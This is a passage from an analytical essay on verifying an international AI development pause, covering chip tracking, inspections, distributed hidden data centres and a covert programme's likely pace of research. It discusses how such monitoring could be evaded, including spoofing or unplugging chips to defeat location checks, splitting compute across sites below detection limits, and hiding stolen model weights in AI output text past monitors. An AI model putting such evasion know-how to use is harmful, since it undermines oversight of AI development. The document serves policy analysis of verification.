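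Small experiments would be nearly impossible to find. Scher cites research which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken less than the computing power of eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert programme would still need a bigger, more visible site to test them properly.

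Staff who learn about the programme might report it. Scher suggests rewarding them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. There might be no penalties to collect under an agreement, so the parties would have to provide the money in advance. A reward of $100 million would be less than 1% of the example fleet's cost. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since a government could threaten relatives who stayed behind.

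Whistleblowers can report only what they know. Technicians who replace broken servers at a military data centre may not know that its chips are undeclared, and the few people who do know would be the ones the government had vetted most carefully. Large rewards would also attract false reports, some perhaps from a rival government, so monitors would need a way to check them.

### Challenge inspections

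Inspectors can check a report by visiting the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has used this power since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments may fear being embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, or having to reveal how they learned about the site.

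Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches under an AI agreement. This might make search requests more routine and less like public accusations. But it would also add a step during which someone could warn the site. The host could still delay or refuse a search, as it could under any of these proposals.

Inspectors would also have to choose which buildings to visit. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could hold a secret data centre, and one of them does. That building has a constant electricity load, unusual cooling equipment and armed guards. If each feature is also found in a tenth of the other buildings, and the features are unrelated, about ten other buildings will have all three. Inspectors could visit all eleven or so and find the data centre.

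In practice the list would be longer because the features often go together. A cryptocurrency mine has a constant load and unusual cooling for the same reason, and its owner may well hire guards to protect the machines. To shorten the list, inspectors would need other kinds of evidence, such as a report from someone who had worked in the building.

### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification works by timing a chip's replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres of cable between the server and the chip.

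If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip after four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away by cable. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 600 kilometres. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer but can't make it seem closer.

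The test is less useful near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a reply received there after four milliseconds could have come from either Vietnam or China. Slow or indirect internet connections cause the same problem because they lengthen the delay. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

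An accuracy of 20 miles is enough for most export controls, which mainly depend on which country a chip is in. Under an agreement, monitors would need to know which building it is in. A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers about 3,300 square kilometres, over four times the area of Singapore. A state could move chips from a declared data centre to a secret one across the city, and the test might not detect the move.

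The test also works only if the chip responds. A smuggler can leave a chip unplugged, and someone who extracts its key can make another device respond in its place. A missing response is still useful, particularly if thousands of one customer's chips stop responding in the same week, because investigators then know which chips to ask about and where they last were. But chips also stop responding when their owners repair or store them. Chips that were never enrolled in the scheme, including any that a factory left out of its records, would give no signal.

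### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States may soon require checks on exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version of it in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose location signals or accept audits at the customer's site instead.

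Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits. Owners who know when auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, so Rehman wants random visits or visits at very short notice. This seems right, especially since the Supermicro defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with replica servers for an audit.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. Foster plans a stricter bill that would make advanced GPUs check for a valid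 licence before they could connect. Such a lock would hinder a covert programme more than tracking would, provided the state's engineers couldn't remove it.

By early December the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on 3 December to include it and two other chip bills (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). At a Senate hearing the same day, Jensen Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The defence bill's text, released on 8 December, included new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote on the bill within days, but it was not yet law.

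On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates where chips are from signal delays and server data, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

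Nvidia's requirement would have applied to a company like Megaspeed, but presumably not to a smuggler posing as a property company. The Chip Security Act covers more customers, but only for chips that leave the United States. An agreement would also have to cover chips inside the United States and chips made by Huawei, which neither measure does.

### One large site or many small ones

To avoid detection by satellite, a state could spread its chips over many buildings and train one model across all of them. In this distributed training, each site works on a different part of the training data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The sites then exchange and combine their results. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of 16-bit changes is 200 gigabytes, which takes about a minute to send at 25 gigabits a second but nearly half an hour at one gigabit a second. Developers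 can reduce the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer between exchanges, though this makes training somewhat less efficient.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines a weakness in the group's own treaty. The treaty bans unregistered chips from training together if they exceed 16 H100e in total, even in different buildings. But someone who owned thousands of small clusters, each below the limit, could deny that any of them was part of a larger network. MIRI built a simulator to estimate how well such a network could train a model. The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

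MIRI proposes limiting memory as well as computing power. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Otherwise, someone could keep an unregistered cluster of about 48 A100s, which have roughly the computing power of 16 H100s. With 80 gigabytes each, the A100s would have three times the memory of the H100s and could train a larger model. MIRI calculates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model across unregistered clusters and require five times as many clusters.

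The network would then need tens of thousands of clusters, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI thinks somebody would almost certainly report the network. MIRI's proposed treaty would also let the United States and China inspect sites at random, and inspectors who found one cluster might trace its internet traffic to others. MIRI acknowledges that the operator could disguise the traffic.

A state could put its chips in one huge site, tens of thousands of tiny ones, or something in between. The table compares three ways of housing 500,000 H100s.

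| Number of sites | Power per site | Visibility to satellites | Share of the fleet lost if inspectors find one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 MW | Very high | 100% |
| 70 | 10 MW | Near the limit of detection | 1.4% |
| 31,250 | 22 kW | None | 0.003% |

More sites mean more chances of a mistake. If each of the 70 sites had a 1% chance of discovery in a year, inspectors would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one. With 31,250 sites, inspectors would find about three a year on average even if each site had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery. But three sites this small would hold only 48 chips in total, which a government could blame on a private company or a university.

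The middle option looks most dangerous for an agreement. Seventy sites are few enough for a state to staff with people it trusts and connect with fast private cables, and each is near the size below which satellites can't reliably detect a site. Discovery of one site would still be serious for the government, because 7,000 undeclared H100s are hard to explain as a clerical error. Inspectors might then find the other sites by following staff or network cables.

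### Adding up weak signals

No single method is likely to find a carefully hidden site, but several weak ones together might. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in any year satellites have a 15% chance of finding it, electricity records 10%, purchases and payments 10%, the tracking of specialists 10%, and whistleblowers 15%. If the methods are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 53%, so inspectors would have a 47% chance of finding the site in the first year. If the results in each year were also independent of those in other years, the chance of finding it would rise to 85% after three years and 96% after five.

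In practice, the methods are not independent, because the same precautions can defeat several of them. A state that puts its data centre underground, gives it a private power station and staffs it with vetted soldiers makes all five less likely to work. Suppose there is an even chance that the state is good at hiding its data centre. If it is, each method has a fifth of the chance of working given above. If it isn't, each has 1.8 times the original chance, so each method's average chance stays the same.

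| Years of searching | Chance of finding the site if methods are independent | Chance if concealment affects all methods | Chance if the site is well hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 41% | 11% |
| 3 | 85% | 64% | 31% |
| 5 | 96% | 73% | 46% |

Results from one method can also guide another. Satellite analysts can use a whistleblower's report to decide where to look, and an agency may decide to interview a buyer's staff after an odd purchase. In the example, each method works alone, so a well-run search could do better than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods that don't depend on each other. For instance, a roof can hide cooling equipment from a satellite, but not from the people who maintain the equipment.

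If a site in the example were still undiscovered after five years of searches, it would almost certainly be one of the well-hidden ones. Another year of the same searches would have only an 11% chance of finding it. Inspectors would probably do better with a method that the state hadn't prepared for.

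## What a diverted stock of chips could achieve

A well-hidden site might run for years before inspectors found it. What it could achieve in that time depends partly on the size of the largest training run it could carry out, but more on how quickly the programme could improve its methods.

### What the chips would be needed for

A programme that only trained one model would be repeating what other developers already knew how to do. To get ahead, it would also need chips to test new ideas and, if AIs were doing the research, to run those AIs.

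Running the AIs would probably take fewer chips than their experiments. AIs write text in tokens, each about three quarters of a word. If an AI that does research uses 200 billion weights for every token, each token takes about 4 × 10^11 operations, or two per weight. At a tenth of its peak rate, an H100 could produce 250 tokens a second, enough for five AIs that each write 50 tokens a second. So 100,000 H100s could run 500,000 AI researchers, far more than the people who do such work today. But the other 400,000 chips in the example fleet would give each of those AIs less than one H100 for experiments.

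Whether this is enough depends on the size of the experiments. The small experiments that Scher considers nearly undetectable use less than roughly 10^21 FLOP. At the other extreme, Berg and Ho estimated that an open American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. The table shows how many runs of different sizes the example fleet could complete if it did nothing else, ran at 40% of peak performance and had no chip failures.

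| Size of run | FLOP | Runs a year on 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a small idea | 10^21 | 6.3 million |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 300 |
| Grok 3 | 4 × 10^26 | 16 |
| Open American national project | 2 × 10^29 | One every 32 years |

The programme would have plenty of chips for small tests. Many results from small tests don't hold up in a large model, and the programme would have far fewer chips for checking which ones do.

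### How a smaller share slows research

Economists often model research with an equation that fits this problem quite well:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so the left side is how fast they improve. E is the compute available for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how strongly the pace of research depends on compute. This version leaves out the number of researchers, which is reasonable if the programme has more AIs to do research than it has compute for their experiments.

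Suppose a covert programme and a leading lab start with the same methods, and each keeps a constant number of chips. The time each needs to reach a given level of efficiency is then proportional to 1/E^λ. The table shows how long the programme would take to repeat one year of the lab's algorithmic research. AI Futures Project estimates that a covert programme would have a thirtieth of a lab's compute, and the 500,000 H100e in its story would be roughly a ninetieth.

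| λ | With 1/30 of the lab's compute | With 1/90 of the lab's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 90 years |
| 0.7 | 11 years | 23 years |
| 0.5 | 5.5 years | 9.5 years |
| 0.3 | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |

In the AI Futures Project's story, the covert programme takes more than ten years to do what an open race would have done in about one year. That fits a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, though the group's own model is more detailed. Nobody outside the companies seems to know the true value. Scher notes that previous studies disagree about how much a shortage of compute would hold back automated AI research.

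### Where the 10% comes from

AI Futures Project estimates a chance of around 10% that a covert programme would reach top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) undetected before 2040. TED-AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The group combined a model of AI progress with a model of hidden sites. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages. In the first, AIs take over all of a company's coding. The model predicts when this will happen by extending the trend in the length of coding tasks AIs can complete, as measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. It then adjusts for changes in compute and staff, and for the help AIs already give researchers.

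Faster coding helps a company prepare experiments but doesn't give it more chips to run them on, so improvements in coding matter less and less. Next, AIs get better at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until they match the best human researcher. In the last stage, AIs do all the research and pass the TED-AI milestone on the way to superintelligence.

Once AIs do all the research, progress could speed up or slow down. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, and no new chips or improvements in coding, each doubling of the AIs' research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. The first ten doublings together then take about 26 times as long as the first alone.

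In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings get shorter. If each took 30% less time than the last, ten would take only about three times as long as the first. Doublings shorten at least that quickly in 17% of simulations. A covert programme can't add chips to make up for slow progress, as a company can, so its prospects depend heavily on which case is true.

The 10% also accounts for the chance that inspectors find the programme. If inspectors would find half of such programmes before 2040, and the chance of discovery did not depend on a programme's speed, then about 20% of programmes would be fast enough to reach TED-AI by then. If inspectors would find three quarters, the share would be 40%. AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would very likely find a programme the size of the one in its story, so the shortage of chips may offer considerably less protection by itself than the 10% suggests.

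The programme in the story is slower than that. One of AI Futures Project's readers inferred from the story that the programme would reach TED-AI in about 2043 and superintelligence a year later. But the programme has only a third of the supplement's median number of chips.

These odds are mostly judgement. AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the model's settings and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of when automation will arrive more than its forecast of how fast AI would improve afterwards, and a covert programme's progress depends mainly on that speed.

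### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes to train a model of the same ability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. At the frontier, it grew about twelvefold a year, according to Epoch AI's figures. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, so algorithms must have become about 2.4 to 3 times as efficient each year.

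A programme that trains on a thirtieth of a lab's compute needs algorithms 30 times as efficient to produce an equally capable model. That gain would take about three years if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and more than eight if it grew 1.5-fold a year. At the slower rate, a programme with a ninetieth of the lab's compute would need eleven years.

But efficiency gains on large training runs may not carry over to small ones. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on scale. By one estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the researchers could trace less than a hundredfold of this gain to innovations tested at small scale. Most of the gain they could explain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs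 grows with the size of the training run.

A 22,000-fold gain is about 14 doublings and a hundredfold gain is fewer than seven, so more than half of the progress either depended on scale or remains unexplained. That share is below the 90% one participant in the discussion of Plan A suggested, but a covert programme would still benefit less from many published methods than a large company would.

The pattern may not continue. AI Futures Project suggests that developers with a huge number of AI researchers could move to research that needs more thinking and fewer experiments. Its model does not include this shift. A covert programme would have more reason than anyone to make it, so the model probably underestimates how fast such a programme would progress.

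### Methods and weights that leak

A covert programme could use improvements that others discovered. If Plan A's companies published a method that halved the compute needed for training, the programme could do twice as much training without having to get more chips past inspectors, at least if the method worked on its smaller runs.

One of AI Futures Project's readers suggested that companies forced to publish might turn to research that rivals couldn't use without particular data or hardware. That would also help keep discoveries from a covert programme. But AI Futures Project thinks some algorithmic progress is unavoidable, because safety research will probably produce some as a side effect.

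Stolen weights would help even more than published methods, because the training is already done and the thief needs only enough chips to run the model. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of Plan A, legally developed AIs reach the level of top human geniuses in the mid-2030s and stop there while researchers work on safety. A covert programme that copied one would have something like TED-AI without building it. Even if each AI needed ten times as much compute as in the calculation above, 100,000 H100s could run 50,000 of them, and the programme could use them for the research that everyone else had agreed to postpone.

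Plan A's security is meant to prevent this. Astral Codex Ten explains that the data centres' outgoing connections would be so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, and that guards would search people for memory sticks. But the AIs would also send text to customers. A million AIs each writing ten words a second would produce about 60 megabytes a second, and a model with five trillion 16-bit weights takes up 10 terabytes. If all that text were stolen weights in disguise, the whole model would be out in about two days. A thief could hide weights in only a small fraction of the text, so their security would depend on how well monitors could spot hidden data.

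A reader asked AI Futures Project to estimate how much information someone could hide this way. The reader noted that the plan gives precise targets for counting compute but none for hidden messages, or for how often users could trick a legal AI into doing forbidden work. These omissions seem serious, because a programme that got regular help from legal AIs would be much less limited by its own chips.

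Before an agreement starts, a government could order its own companies to hand over their model weights, so it may not need to steal any. A programme could also start from models that anyone can download. Another reader of AI Futures Project's plan worried that newly published techniques could make these old models dangerous. A covert programme would therefore start with at least the best AI available in its own country. If China insisted on catching up with American models as a condition of the deal, as one reader expected, its programme would start with even more capable models.

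### A fleet without replacements

A programme that can't get new chips will slowly lose the ones it has. If it started with 500,000 chips and 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, about 195,000 would be left after ten years, compared with about 300,000 at 5%. Neither figure is a measured retirement rate. The table also includes a 20% rate, which is closer to one reader's impression that most chips break after about five years.

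| Chips lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Work done in 10 years, compared with no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 387,000 | 299,000 | 78% |
| 9% | 312,000 | 195,000 | 65% |
| 20% | 164,000 | 54,000 | 40% |

The last column matters most for research, because the results of early experiments remain useful after the chips fail. If 9% of the chips failed each year, the programme would run about a third fewer experiments over the decade than if none failed. This would slow research much less than starting with a thirtieth of a lab's compute.

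Better algorithms could also offset the losses. A fleet that shrinks by 9% a year can still train an equally capable model each year if algorithms become about 10% more efficient annually. Recent progress has been much faster than that, so chip failures would seriously limit the programme only if an agreement almost stopped algorithmic research, as MIRI's treaty aims to do, or if far more than 9% of the chips failed each year.

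The programme could still have trouble with its largest training runs, which need many working chips at once. If 9% of its chips failed each year, a run that had taken 100 days on the full fleet would take more than 250 days after ten years. If the programme expected this, it would probably do its largest training runs early and use the surviving chips to run the resulting AIs.

### Starting before or after AI can do the research

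The scenario's deal begins a year before any company has an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. A covert programme starting then would have good coding tools but still rely on people for much of its work. It would have to develop its own automated coder on its small stock of chips, or wait until it could copy one.

If the deal began a year or two later, the government could copy an automated coder, or something better, before inspectors arrived. The programme would then start with hundreds of thousands of skilled AI workers. It would still be short of chips for experiments, but it would have less work left to do.

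With Lifland's settings, AI Futures Project's model gives a 26% chance that a leading company would go from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance that it would do so within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% to account for factors the model omits. One of those factors is AIs designing and building better chips, which a covert programme couldn't use, so the lower figures are probably the better starting point.

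With a thirtieth of the compute and a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, a covert programme would take about 5.5 to 11 years to do what a company does in one. If the deal began just after the automated coder, the 26% chance of superintelligence within one year would become a 26% chance within 5.5 to 11 years. If it began a year earlier, the programme would first have to do another year's worth of a company's work. On these rough numbers, that would add another 5.5 to 11 years, so the 26% chance would apply to a period of 11 to 22 years.

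This is an approximation. The original forecasts assume that the company's compute keeps growing, so a programme with a fixed stock would be slower, though published methods would make it faster. The calculation still helps explain why the group thinks covert projects become much more worrying once the automated coder exists.

An agreement may well start on the wrong side of that line. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project reported that AI coding had progressed faster over the previous few months than it had expected. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate. After seeing Anthropic's Opus 4.6, he lowered this to one year. In the discussion of Plan A, a member of AI Futures Project gave a median AI timeline of 2028 or 2029, without specifying a milestone. The deal in the scenario begins in 2029.

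### Findings that would change the estimate

AI companies could measure λ more directly than anyone has in public by giving similar teams the same research problem and very different numbers of chips. If a team with a tenth of the chips made a fifth of the progress, λ would be about 0.7, and a covert programme with a thirtieth of a lab's compute would need 11 years to do one year of the lab's research. If the team made half as much progress, λ would be about 0.3 and the programme would need less than three years. In that case, an agreement that relied on the programme needing a decade would be unsafe, even if the chip count was accurate.

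The teams should include AIs as well as people, because AI researchers might be better at getting results from small experiments. The companies would also need to test the winning ideas in large models. If most ideas failed at that scale, a covert programme's millions of small tests would be worth much less than one would expect from their number.

Data could also matter. AI Futures Project's model assumes that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, but Lifland thinks a shortage of data could slow AI down. One of the project's readers finds it plausible that data will start to replace compute as the main limit by 2028–2030. A shortage of data could hurt a covert programme more than a company, because companies can learn from the work their AIs do for millions of customers, and a covert programme has no customers. But the programme could generate its own data if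 the most useful data came from tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.
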